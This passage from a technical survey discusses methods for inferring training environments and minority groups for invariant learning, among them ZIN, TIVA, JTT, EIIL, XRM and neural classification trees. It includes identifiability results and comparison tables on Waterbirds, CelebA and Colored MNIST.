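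When $p_s$ is 0.999 and 0.9, the two halves are more alike, and worst accuracy falls to 75.9% for ZIN and 76.5% for IRM. Most of the loss therefore comes from the similarity of the environments, and very little from having to infer them. The true partition does not always give the best accuracy. In a spatial experiment with four recorded environments, two with $p_s=0.999$ and two with 0.7, ZIN scored 87.2% and IRM 82.2%. ZIN had merged the environments with the same $p_s$, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the overlap between the recorded environments made them less effective for IRM.

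On real data, it is harder to know whether an auxiliary variable qualifies. Lin and colleagues use causal graphs to derive the rule that $Z$ may be neither a direct cause nor an effect of the label, and that the invariant features must block any path between the two. The time, coordinates and temperature at which a photograph was taken are plausible candidates. The researchers tried two choices of $Z$ for classifying land cover from satellite data, training on data from outside Africa and testing on data from Africa. Location gave an accuracy of 66.1% and climate variables 62.5%, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. They attribute the lower accuracy with climate variables to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

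The CelebA task is to predict whether a person is smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. ZIN does not receive gender, but it may use up to seven other annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under eyes and chubby.

| Method | Gender labels in training | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 47.6% |
| EIIL | No | 50.5% |
| ZIN, one attribute | No | 47.6% |
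| ZIN, four attributes | No | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven attributes | No | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 58.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 75.0% |

Using one attribute is no better than using none, presumably because one attribute carries too little information about gender to satisfy the second condition. Using seven closes most of the gap to IRM, but adding attributes increases the risk of including one that violates the first condition. For instance, cheekbones probably look higher when a person smiles, which would make the cheekbone annotation an effect of the label.

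### Looking for the auxiliary variable among the inputs

Choosing $Z$ by hand requires some knowledge of how the data arose. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a method meant to work without that knowledge. TIVA searches the input for a part $u(X)$ that is statistically independent of the label, and splits the data by that part. A time stamp in the corner of an animal photograph might qualify if it is unrelated to which animal is shown but related to the background.

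Tan and colleagues argue for independence using a causal graph of the variables. They assume that the graph is *faithful*, which means that two variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, and never because two influences happen to cancel. Under this assumption, a variable that is independent of the label cannot be one of its effects. Such a variable adds nothing to the prediction once the direct causes of the label are known. Since the direct causes are the invariant features here, ZIN's first condition follows. For the second condition, TIVA requires $u(X)$ to be informative about how every spurious feature relates to the label.

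The advantage is that we can check independence from the label on the data, whereas ZIN's first condition refers to invariant features that nobody has found yet. But much depends on faithfulness, as the two-feature example shows. Let $u(X)$ record whether the shape and the color match each other. They match in 67.5% of the images whatever the label, so $u(X)$ is independent of the label and passes the check. Shape agrees with the label 94% of the time when the two match and 35% when they don't, while color agrees 94% and 65% of the time. In the shape world, this split makes the invariant feature look less stable than the spurious one. Assuming faithfulness rules out such a $u(X)$, but a network that searches for any function of the input that is independent of the label could still find it.

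TIVA has two versions. For tables of numbers, it trains a predictor with a penalty on the number of inputs used, then builds the split from the inputs the predictor left out. This is an approximation, because the predictor may also leave out an input that is related to the label but redundant. For images, TIVA trains an encoder whose output should help reconstruct the image but not allow another network to predict the label.

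The results are mixed. On CelebA, the image version has a worst accuracy of 60.3%, well above ERM and EIIL, without using annotated attributes. The version for tables, applied to features from a pretrained network, scores 45.7%, slightly below ERM. Both versions score about 68% on the land cover task, higher than ZIN. In the hardest setting of the time experiment, with $p_v=0.8$ and $p_s$ at 0.999 and 0.9, both versions have a worst accuracy below 35%, compared with 59.4% for EIIL and 64.7% for ZIN.

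### Known environments and hidden features

A complete record of the environments is not enough if the features are hidden. A photograph's pixels, for example, do not list the animal's shape as a separate entry. Sun, Wu and colleagues assume in *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts* (2021) that each image arises from a causal factor, which determines the label, and another factor, such as the background. A hidden common cause links the two. In their example, a photographer goes out on sunny mornings, when dogs are on the grass, or on snowy evenings, when cats are in the snow. The auxiliary variable is an index of the domain each image came from.

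The theorem states that the causal factor and the other factor can each be recovered without mixing the two. The order and offset of the numbers that describe each factor remain ambiguous. The theorem assumes that the process that turns the factors into an image is invertible, that the distributions belong to a certain family, and that the mix of hidden causes differs enough between domains. This last assumption requires at least as many domains as the hidden cause has values.

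Irrelevant predictors can cause another ambiguity, even in linear regression. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* gives each predictor either one coefficient for all environments or a separate coefficient in each, and infers which from the data. A predictor unrelated to the response fits either description, so adding it to an invariant set produces another invariant set. The paper shows that the posterior concentrates on this whole family of sets. A second selection step then finds the smallest set.

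### Several measurements per example

Without an auxiliary variable, the structure of the examples can still help. A mixture model describes the pooled data as

$$P(x)=\sum_{c=1}^r \pi_c P_c(x),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of context $c$ and $P_c$ is the distribution within it. If $P_c$ can be anything, there are many ways to divide $P$ into parts. One remedy is to restrict the form of the parts, for example to Gaussian distributions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, leave the form open and assume instead that each example has several measurements that are independent of one another within a context. An example would be patients with one of two unrecorded diseases who all take the same three tests, if the errors of the tests are unrelated.

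The theorem requires a known number of contexts and at least three measurements. For each measurement, the distributions in the different contexts must also be *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. With two contexts, this means that every measurement must have a different distribution in each. The pooled data then determine the share of each context and the distribution of each measurement within it, but not which context is which. If the label is one of the measurements, this is enough to calculate a given model's risk in each context.

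Two measurements are too few because they leave more unknowns than the data can determine. With two contexts and two yes-or-no tests, there are five unknowns: the share of the first context and the rate of positive results for each test in each context. The pooled data provide only three free probabilities, because the probabilities of the four possible pairs of results add up to 1. A third test raises the number of unknowns and the number of free probabilities to seven each.

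A model can have fewer unknowns than free probabilities and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues discuss a known case with three contexts and four yes-or-no measurements, where there are 14 unknowns and 15 free probabilities, but infinitely many sets of parameters produce the same data. They prove that $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ yes-or-no measurements are enough for $r$ contexts, which gives five for three or four contexts and nine for sixteen. This result is *generic*, meaning that it holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which a randomly chosen value would avoid with probability 1.

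The theorem does not guarantee that the classes are the contexts we care about. In the two-feature example, each image has three yes-or-no measurements: shape, color and label. Shape and color are independent once the label is known. The theorem therefore applies with two classes, and in the unique solution the hidden class is the label itself. This solution does not recover the two environments, because shape and color still depend on each other within each environment.

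### Several observations from one context

Sometimes nobody recorded the contexts, but we do know that certain observations share one. A hospital may send its scans in batches, or a writer may fill a whole page with digits. A bag of biased coins is the simplest example. Suppose there are two types of coin, and consider two possible bags:

- In bag A, half of the coins land heads 30% of the time and half land heads 70% of the time.
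- In bag B, 80% of the coins land heads 40% of the time and 20% land heads 90% of the time.

We draw many coins and toss each one the same number of times.

| Tosses per coin | Event | Bag A | Bag B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Heads both times | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | Heads all three times | 18.5% | 19.7% |

With one toss per coin, the bags are indistinguishable no matter how many coins are tossed. Two tosses per coin are still not enough, because the 50% and 29% figures determine all the probabilities for two tosses. Three tosses separate the bags, and three are enough in general for two types of coin. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) proves that $2m-1$ observations per group identify any mixture of $m$ components, with no assumptions about the components. "Identify" here means that no other mixture with the same number of components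 or fewer fits the data, though one with more components might.

For ten contexts, this rule requires groups of 19, but fewer are enough if the contexts differ in more varied ways. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) lists two such cases. Groups of three are enough if the components are linearly independent, and groups of two if they satisfy a stronger condition called joint irreducibility. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, cover the cases in between. If every set of $k$ components is linearly independent, then

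$$\frac{2m-1}{k-1}$$

observations per group are enough, rounded up to a whole number, and no smaller number works in general. Coins have $k=2$, since a toss has only two outcomes and any three coins are linearly dependent. This gives $2m-1$ again. Ten components with $k=5$ would need groups of five. An observation as rich as an image could allow a large $k$, although identifiability says nothing about how many images it takes to estimate the components well.

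Even perfect knowledge of the bag does not reveal the type of every coin. If a coin from bag A lands heads three times, there is a 93% probability that it is the 70% type. If it lands heads twice and tails once, the probability is 70%. Tossing the same coin more times would reduce this uncertainty, but tossing other coins would not.

### Contexts that persist over time

Neighboring observations in sensor readings, speech and brain recordings often share a context, although the data do not come in labeled groups. A *hidden Markov model* describes such data as coming from a system that is in one of several hidden states at each step. The observation and the next state each depend only on the current state. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state.

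Gassiat and colleagues proved in 2016 that the distribution of three consecutive observations can identify a hidden Markov model's transition probabilities and its observation distributions, whatever their form, up to label swapping. As with three measurements in an ordinary mixture, this works because the three observations are independent given the middle state. The number of states must be known, and the transition matrix must have full rank. If the next state did not depend on the current one, the order of the observations would contain no information, and the data would reduce to a mixture with one observation per context.

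*Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä and Hyvärinen, 2020) restates this theorem but omits its requirement that the states' observation distributions be linearly independent. Without that requirement, three observations can be too few. A model with three states and yes-or-no observations has nine unknowns (six free transition probabilities and three observation probabilities), but three observations supply only seven free probabilities. Allman and colleagues' results on hidden Markov models show that five consecutive observations are generically enough in this case. With three possible outcomes instead of two, three observations are enough.

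Hälvä and Hyvärinen use the hidden state in place of an auxiliary variable. Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) tries to recover independent sources from data that are an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. This is impossible if the draws are independent and the mixing function is unrestricted. Earlier methods solved the problem with a recorded auxiliary variable, such as the number of the time segment, on which the sources' distributions depend. Researchers often cut a recording into segments of equal length, but if the system moves back and forth between five states, this produces far too many segments and ignores that states return.

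In the new model, the hidden state sets the distributions of the sources. Hälvä and Hyvärinen prove that the model is identifiable for a general invertible mixing function, which a neural network can approximate. Training alternates between computing the posterior over states at every moment from the whole sequence and updating the parameters with each observation weighted by that posterior. The result includes the sources and a soft division of the recording into contexts. A method such as IRM could use that division, since it needs examples grouped by context but doesn't need the contexts to be named.

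### Proxies of a latent subgroup

A proxy is a noisy sign of the context, such as a patient's region of residence when the relevant context is income. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study a model trained at one hospital and used at another. Both hospitals serve the same unrecorded subgroups, but in different proportions. Within each subgroup, everything works the same way at both hospitals. The first hospital records four things:

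- the input $X$, such as measurements from the patient's health record;
- a concept $C$, such as a physician's summary of the infection;
- the label $Y$, the disease;
- a proxy $W$ of the subgroup $U$.

The second hospital provides only inputs. The goal is to find the best predictor of the disease there. If $p$ denotes probabilities at the first hospital and $q$ at the second, that predictor is

$$q(Y\mid X)\ \propto\ \sum_{i} p(Y\mid X,U=i)\,p(U=i\mid X)\,\frac{q(U=i)}{p(U=i)}.$$

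The formula reweights the subgroups according to how much more or less common they are at the second hospital. Suppose subgroup 1 makes up 10% of patients at the first hospital and 90% at the second. For an input that is equally common in both subgroups, the disease has probability 0.9 in subgroup 1 and 0.2 in subgroup 2. The correct prediction is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 at the first hospital and 0.83 at the second. Unlabeled inputs are enough to find the new proportions. If a test is positive for 80% of subgroup 1 and 20% of subgroup 2, and 74% of all patients at the second hospital test positive, then 90% of all patients there belong to subgroup 1.

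These calculations require the distributions within each subgroup, but nobody recorded the subgroups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover the distributions by comparing two tables for patients with the same concept value $c$. The first shows how often each input occurs with each proxy value, and the second shows how often each such pair occurs with a particular diagnosis $y$. Both tables are sums over the same subgroups and differ only in that the second multiplies each subgroup's contribution by its disease rate, $p(y\mid c,U)$. Dividing the second table by the first, as matrices, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are these rates and whose eigenvectors reveal the distribution of the proxy in each subgroup. The remaining distributions follow from linear equations. The order of the subgroups remains unknown, but this does not matter because the formula sums over them.

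The theorem depends on strong independence assumptions. Within a subgroup, the proxy must be unrelated to everything else, and the input may affect the disease only through the concept. The input and the proxy must each have at least as many distinct values as there are subgroups. The disease rates must also differ between subgroups, because equal eigenvalues would leave the eigenvectors ambiguous. Every subgroup at the second hospital must also occur at the first.

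The evidence comes from simulations with 10,000 examples, in which one subgroup's share rises from 10% to 90%. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score after the shift |
|---|---|
| ERM on the original data | 0.686 |
| Autoencoder without the assumed structure | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder with the assumed structure | 0.813 |
| Reweighting with the true subgroups known | 0.917 |
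| ERM on labeled data from after the shift | 0.919 |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them. Here, the compressed form represents the subgroup. The autoencoder improves on ERM only when its design reflects the assumed independence. About half of the gap to the best scores remains, even though the simulation satisfies the assumptions. The method based directly on eigenvectors did worse than unadapted ERM when the proxy was very noisy.

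### Which assumptions the data can test

Some of these assumptions have observable consequences. For mixtures with several measurements, Allman and colleagues restate linear independence as a property of the pooled distribution of pairs of measurements. With two contexts, each measurement only needs to be statistically dependent on at least one other, which is easy to check. Similarly, a two-state hidden Markov model can be recovered from three readings only if consecutive readings depend on each other.

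Extra measurements make it possible to test the whole model. With two contexts and three yes-or-no tests, the model has seven unknowns for seven free probabilities, so it can fit a wide range of data even if it is false. A fourth test gives nine unknowns for 15 free probabilities, and a false model will then usually fit badly. Likewise, with three tosses per coin, the claim that there are only two types of coin is almost impossible to refute. A fourth toss adds a number that can be predicted from the other three if the claim is true.

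Assumptions about the role of an unobserved variable are harder to test. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are typically untestable because nobody observes the subgroup. ZIN's first condition is partly testable. Provided the inputs include the invariant features, the condition is false if no set of features has a stable relation to the label across all values of $Z$.

But finding a steady set does not prove the condition true. In the dated images, the label might really follow the shape, with annotators who become less careful in June. Shape might then agree with the label 80% of the time before June and 70% afterward, while color agrees 85% of the time throughout. These dated data would be exactly the same as those of the color world. ZIN would select color, and no test on the inputs, labels and dates could reveal the mistake without someone knowing that the annotators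 had changed.

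## Inferring training groups from a model's mistakes

Many datasets have no dates, batches or proxies that could reveal the contexts, only inputs and labels. Methods for such data commonly assume that an ordinary network learns the easy spurious feature first. If so, the examples it gets wrong are those on which that feature is misleading. In Waterbirds, a model that has learned only the background misclassifies exactly the two rare groups. A second model can then be trained with more weight on those examples.

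*Majority examples* are those whose spurious attribute matches the label, such as waterbirds on water. *Minority examples* are the rest.

### The share of minority examples among the mistakes

In practice, no first model follows the background perfectly. Garg and colleagues work out how much this matters when there are two classes and the attribute has two values. Let $r$ be the share of examples whose attribute matches the label, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the first model's prediction departs from the attribute. On a majority example, following the attribute gives the right answer, so the model errs with probability $\epsilon$. On a minority example, following the attribute gives the wrong answer, so the model errs with probability $1-\epsilon$. Bayes' rule then gives the minority share of the mistakes:

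$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{mistake})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-r)}{\epsilon r+(1-\epsilon)(1-r)}.$$

For Waterbirds, $r$ is 0.95, and the formula gives:

| $\epsilon$ | Minority examples that the model gets wrong | Mistakes that are minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 17% |

At $\epsilon=0.2$, the model still errs on most minority examples, but majority examples make up 83% of its mistakes because they are 19 times as common. Minority examples make up the other 17%, compared with 5% of the training set.

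The derivation assumes that $\epsilon$ is the same for majority and minority examples. A network that has partly learned to recognize birds violates this, because it departs from the background mostly when the background is wrong. In that case we need two error rates, $m_{\text{maj}}$ and $m_{\text{min}}$, and the share becomes

$$\frac{(1-r)\,m_{\text{min}}}{r\,m_{\text{maj}}+(1-r)\,m_{\text{min}}}.$$

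The formula also fits some datasets poorly. In CelebA, gender alone is a weak predictor of hair color, so a network would gain little by following it that closely.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn the idea into a simple algorithm, JTT:

1. Train an identification model by ERM for $T$ steps.
2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
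3. Train the final model with a weight of $\lambda$ on the examples in $E$ and a weight of 1 on all others.

The final model therefore minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y),$$

and setting $\lambda=1$ gives back ERM. The number of steps matters because a network that trains for too long fits every example and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the identification model trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues choose $T$ and $\lambda$ using a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

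They also used the hidden group labels to measure how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. The shares below follow from those figures.

| Waterbirds group | Share of training set | Share of error set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% | 72.6% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 53% | 96.3% |
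| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 1% | 99.3% |

Minority examples make up about 46% of the error set, well below the 72% in Garg and colleagues' example. These figures imply that the identification model misclassified about half of the minority examples and 3% of the majority ones, so it had clearly learned something about birds as well as backgrounds.

More than half of the error set are waterbirds on their usual background. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are only 23% of the training set. These images are useful, since worst-group accuracy drops to 80.7% without them. The pattern is stronger in CelebA, where about three quarters of the error set are blond women and 9% are blond men. JTT thus corrects for a rare label as well as a spurious attribute, and part of its gain may come from correcting for the rare label. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled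 as toxic or not, Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO.

JTT needs roughly the right mixture of groups in its error set, but not specific images. Replacing each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy (86.0%).

Keeping the error set fixed after it is collected also helps. Recomputing it every 10 epochs from the final model's mistakes reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs. A related method, which minimizes the loss on the hardest fraction of examples and reselects that fraction at every step, reached 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among its selected examples varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with a constant 19% in JTT's error set.

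### Environment inference for invariant learning

JTT divides the examples by a simple test, whether the first model got them right. EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, instead searches for the division that makes the first model look as unstable as possible:

1. Fix a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually one trained by ERM.
2. Choose soft assignments $q_i(e)$, the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$, to maximize the IRM penalty of the reference model.
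3. Fix the assignments and train a new model on them with IRM or group DRO.

In the second step, the risk of environment $e$ counts each example in proportion to its assignment,

$$\tilde R^e(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big),$$

and the penalty is the size of its slope with respect to the scale factor $w$, at $w=1$. The experiments use two environments.

On Colored MNIST, the search separates the images that the reference model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Suppose the model predicts from color alone with 85% confidence, which is the right level for the pooled data. More confidence would lower the loss on a correctly classified image, where the slope is −0.26, and raise it on a misclassified one, where the slope is 1.47. These slopes cancel in the pool, since 0.85 × 0.26 and 0.15 × 1.47 are both 0.22. They also almost cancel within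 each half of a random split. The penalty is highest when all the correctly classified images go to one environment and all the mistakes to the other, which leaves a slope of size 0.22 in each, weighted by its share of the data.

The two original environments, in which color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, give a penalty of only 0.04 each. The inferred split therefore exposes color about five times as strongly as the original one. Creager and colleagues prove more generally that, when a reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates examples by whether that feature matches the label. On Colored MNIST, EIIL followed by IRM scored 68.4% and IRM with the original environments scored 65.5%, although the gap is about as large as the variation between runs.

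For Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues use group DRO in the third step. Worst-group accuracy rises from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7% with the inferred environments, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. Most minority examples fall into the same inferred environment. Reference models that had not finished training worked better, which fits the assumption that models learn the background first.

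EIIL can also produce the same partition as JTT. On the large CivilComments dataset, EIIL's search was replaced with a shortcut that sorts examples by the reference model's confidence and separates the classes within each confidence level. One resulting environment contained the examples the reference model classified correctly, and the other contained its mistakes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO.

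### Twin networks that copy each other's mistakes

Both methods depend on stopping the first model at the right time. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, try to remove this dependence. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. XRM can then evaluate each training example with the network that didn't train on it and so couldn't have memorized it.

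XRM also deliberately makes the networks more biased. When the network that has not seen an example predicts the wrong class with confidence $p$, XRM may replace the example's label with that prediction. With two classes, it does so with probability $2p-1$, which is 80% at a confidence of 0.9 and zero at 0.5. The other network then trains on the changed label. For example, a landbird on water may be relabeled as a waterbird, which makes that network rely even more on the background. That network's predictions change labels for the first network in the same way.

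After training, XRM puts an example in one environment if either network's prediction differs from the original label, and in the other if both predictions match it. Combining these environments with the class labels gives four inferred groups in Waterbirds. The same rule works for validation data, so no step requires group labels. To choose settings such as the learning rate, Pezeshki and colleagues pick the pair of networks with the most changed labels at the end of training, because they assume that more changes mean more reliance on the spurious feature.

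With these groups, group DRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared to 86.5% and 88.3% with human annotations in the same experiments. On Waterbirds, XRM placed no landbirds on land among the mistakes, so none ended up in the group inferred for landbirds on water.

### Comparison with a second dataset

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) introduces group inference via data comparison (GIC), which requires a second dataset where the spurious attribute has a different relation to the label. In the paper's extreme case, each kind of bird appears on water half the time in the comparison data, while the training data have the usual strong correlation between bird and background. GIC trains a classifier whose output correlates with the label in the training data but not in the comparison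 data. The background meets both conditions, but the bird's shape fails the second because it correlates with the label in both datasets. GIC uses the classifier's output as the inferred attribute and combines it with the label to form the groups.

This method uses more information than JTT, EIIL or XRM because it treats the dataset each example came from as a recorded environment. If color agreed with the label in 85% of the training images and 50% of the comparison images, while shape stayed at 75%, we could tell the shape world from the color world. But someone has to find comparison data in which the spurious relation has changed and the stable one has not.

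### Neural classification trees

The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues build the inferred groups into the final model. The network begins with one output per class and trains for one to three epochs. Each output is then split in two, an "easy" one for the training examples that the network classified correctly and a "hard" one for those it got wrong. Two classes therefore give four outputs, called leaves. The network trains again to predict the leaf instead of the class, and the procedure can be repeated once more.

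For a new image, the leaf with the highest output gives both the predicted class and the inferred group. A waterbird on land should go to the hard waterbird leaf. The hard leaves have their own slightly larger network, on the assumption that their examples need richer features. The method decides when to stop splitting by using the lowest validation accuracy among its inferred groups, so this step doesn't need group labels either.

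Garg and colleagues know the true groups, so they can check how much of each group ends up in the hard leaf of its class after the first split.

| Dataset | Group | Share of training set | Share isolated in the hard leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 3.8% | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 0.9% | 73.3% |
| ISIC | Benign lesion, no colored patch | 51.6% | 47.3% |
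| UMNIST | Digit 8 | 0.5% | 71.4% |
| Colored MNIST, five classes | Digit in an unusual color | 0.5% | 83.7% |

UMNIST is a version of MNIST with very few 8s. ISIC is a collection of skin images in which colored patches appear mainly next to benign lesions. Garg and colleagues count benign lesions without a patch as a minority group, but these make up about half of the ISIC training images, so the ISIC result is better read as a partial separation of two large groups.

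These percentages do not measure how pure the hard leaves are. The easy landbird leaf contains 92.3% of landbirds on land, so up to 7.7% could be in the hard one. At the training set's proportions, the hard leaf would then contain up to 269 landbirds on land, along with 151 landbirds on water. In CelebA, the hard leaf for non-blond people contains 28.7% of non-blond women, the largest group in the dataset.

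### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

Garg and colleagues compare their trees with eight other methods, four of which have not come up so far. Correct-n-contrast (CnC) trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class that the first model classified differently. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on validation data with equal numbers from each group. GEORGE and ExMap infer groups by clustering.

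| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | Copied |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | Copied |
| CnC | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | Copied |
| EIIL | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% | Copied |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | Copied |
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | Copied |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | Copied |
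| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | Copied |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | New |

Only the last row comes from Garg and colleagues' own experiments on these two datasets. They copied the others from earlier papers, whose training and tuning procedures differ. Even for the same method, ERM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.3% in Creager and colleagues' paper and 72.6% in Liu and colleagues'. On CelebA, it ranges from 40.3% in this table to 54.3% in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments, so a lead of two or three points in the table means little.

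The EIIL row is doubtful for another reason. Garg and colleagues attribute both scores to Creager and colleagues, whose main results give 78.7% for Waterbirds and do not include CelebA. Pezeshki and colleagues list EIIL at 78.7% for Waterbirds and 77.8% for CelebA.

The gap between ERM and the better methods is too large to come from such differences. On both datasets, a first model's mistakes contain enough information to recover most of the benefit of group labels. But researchers chose both datasets because ordinary networks are known to do badly on the rare groups, which suits the method.

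### When the first model learns the stable feature

If the first model learns the invariant feature, the methods steer the final model away from it. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST while color agreed with the label in 85% of the pooled training images. With 25% of the labels flipped, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images, so ERM relies more on color. With 5% flipped, shape agrees in 95%, and ERM relies more on shape.

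EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, it failed, while ERM did well. It failed because a reference model that uses shape errs on exactly the images with flipped labels, and splitting the images by whether shape matches the label makes color look invariant. With a reference model that used only color, EIIL did well at every noise level.

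XRM depends less on which feature predicts the label better and more on which is easier to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on four versions of Colored MNIST, including MCOLOR, the reversed dataset on which EIIL scored 17.8%. In all four, color is easier for a network to learn than shape. Depending on the version, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the training images and color in 85%, or the reverse.

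| Invariant feature | Training accuracy of invariant feature | Training accuracy of spurious feature | ERM test accuracy | XRM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (Colored MNIST) | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Color | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Color (MCOLOR) | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM succeeds whenever shape is the invariant feature, even if shape is also the stronger predictor, and fails whenever color is the invariant feature. Averaged over the four versions, ERM scores 66% and XRM 62.5%. The first and last rows have identical pooled training data, as do the two middle rows. Using XRM therefore means assuming that the easy feature is the spurious one. This assumption is often sensible for photographs, where backgrounds are easy to learn and rarely what we care about.

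A milder version of the problem arises when both features are easy. On UMNIST, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% because it classifies most 8s correctly from the start. The trees score 93.7%, so the inferred groups do not improve it.

### Mislabeled examples that look like minority examples

A confident mistake on an unseen example may mean that the example is unusual or that its label is wrong. XRM treats such a mistake as evidence of a minority example. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that CrossSplit, a method for training with noisy labels, splits the data similarly but treats the same kind of mistake as a sign of a wrong label.

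The minority-share formula can measure the confusion. Suppose the first model follows the attribute perfectly, and annotators flip a random share $\eta$ of the labels. The model's prediction then disagrees with the recorded label in two cases: a minority example with a correct label, and a majority example with a wrong one. The share of correctly labeled minority examples among the mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)(1-r)}{\eta r+(1-\eta)(1-r)}.$$

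This is the same expression as before, with the label error rate $\eta$ in place of $\epsilon$. With $r=0.95$ and 5% of the labels wrong, half the mistakes are mislabeled majority examples, even though the first model is ideal. Mislabeled minority examples are grouped with the majority because their background matches the wrong label.

Wrong labels do the most harm in the smallest groups. If 2% of the training labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 70 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird", outnumbering the 55 or so correctly labeled waterbirds on land. JTT would then give extra weight to the mislabeled images too. Annotating the backgrounds would not help, because the group labeled as waterbirds on land would still include those 70 landbirds.

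This problem does not show up in Colored MNIST, even though a quarter of its labels are wrong, because its colors are based on the labels after flipping. Flipped labels are therefore as common among a color-based model's mistakes as among its correct predictions. When people mislabel existing photographs, the background still matches the true class, so the wrong labels are concentrated among the mistakes of a model that relies on the background.

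A model that recognized birds by their shape could tell a waterbird on land from a mislabeled landbird, since its prediction would match the waterbird's label but not the landbird's. But the procedure is meant to produce such a model, so one isn't yet available when the groups are inferred.

### Several spurious features at once

A single split of the training data by the model's mistakes may also be too coarse. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) study methods that infer groups and then look for a predictor that is invariant across them, and propose two criteria the groups must meet.

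*Falsity exposure* requires every useful spurious feature to show its instability. If some function $h$ of the spurious features $X_s$ has the same relation to the label in all groups, it must be unrelated to the label altogether:

$$P(Y\mid h(X_s),g)=P(Y\mid h(X_s),g')\ \text{for all } g,g'\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(Y\mid h(X_s))=P(Y).$$

If the groups violate this, the best predictor that is invariant across them still uses $h(X_s)$, and it fails when that relation changes.

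Suppose the digits have a color that agrees with the label 90% of the time and a small patch that agrees 80% of the time, independently given the label. A first model that uses both cues follows color whenever they conflict, because color is more reliable. Its mistakes are exactly the images whose color does not match the label. Splitting the images by those mistakes exposes color as unstable, because it always matches the label in one part and never in the other. But the patch matches the label in 80% of the images in each part, so it appears as stable to the invariant learner as the digit's shape does.

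*Label balance* requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every group. Without it, a stable feature can look unstable. In JTT's error set for Waterbirds, for example, 72% of the images are waterbirds, compared with 20% of the remaining images. If the shape of a bird indicated its class correctly 90% of the time in both groups, an image with a waterbird's shape would be a waterbird with probability 96% in the error set and 69% outside it. This imbalance does not harm JTT, which does not train for invariance, but an invariance penalty on the same two groups would discourage a model from using shape.

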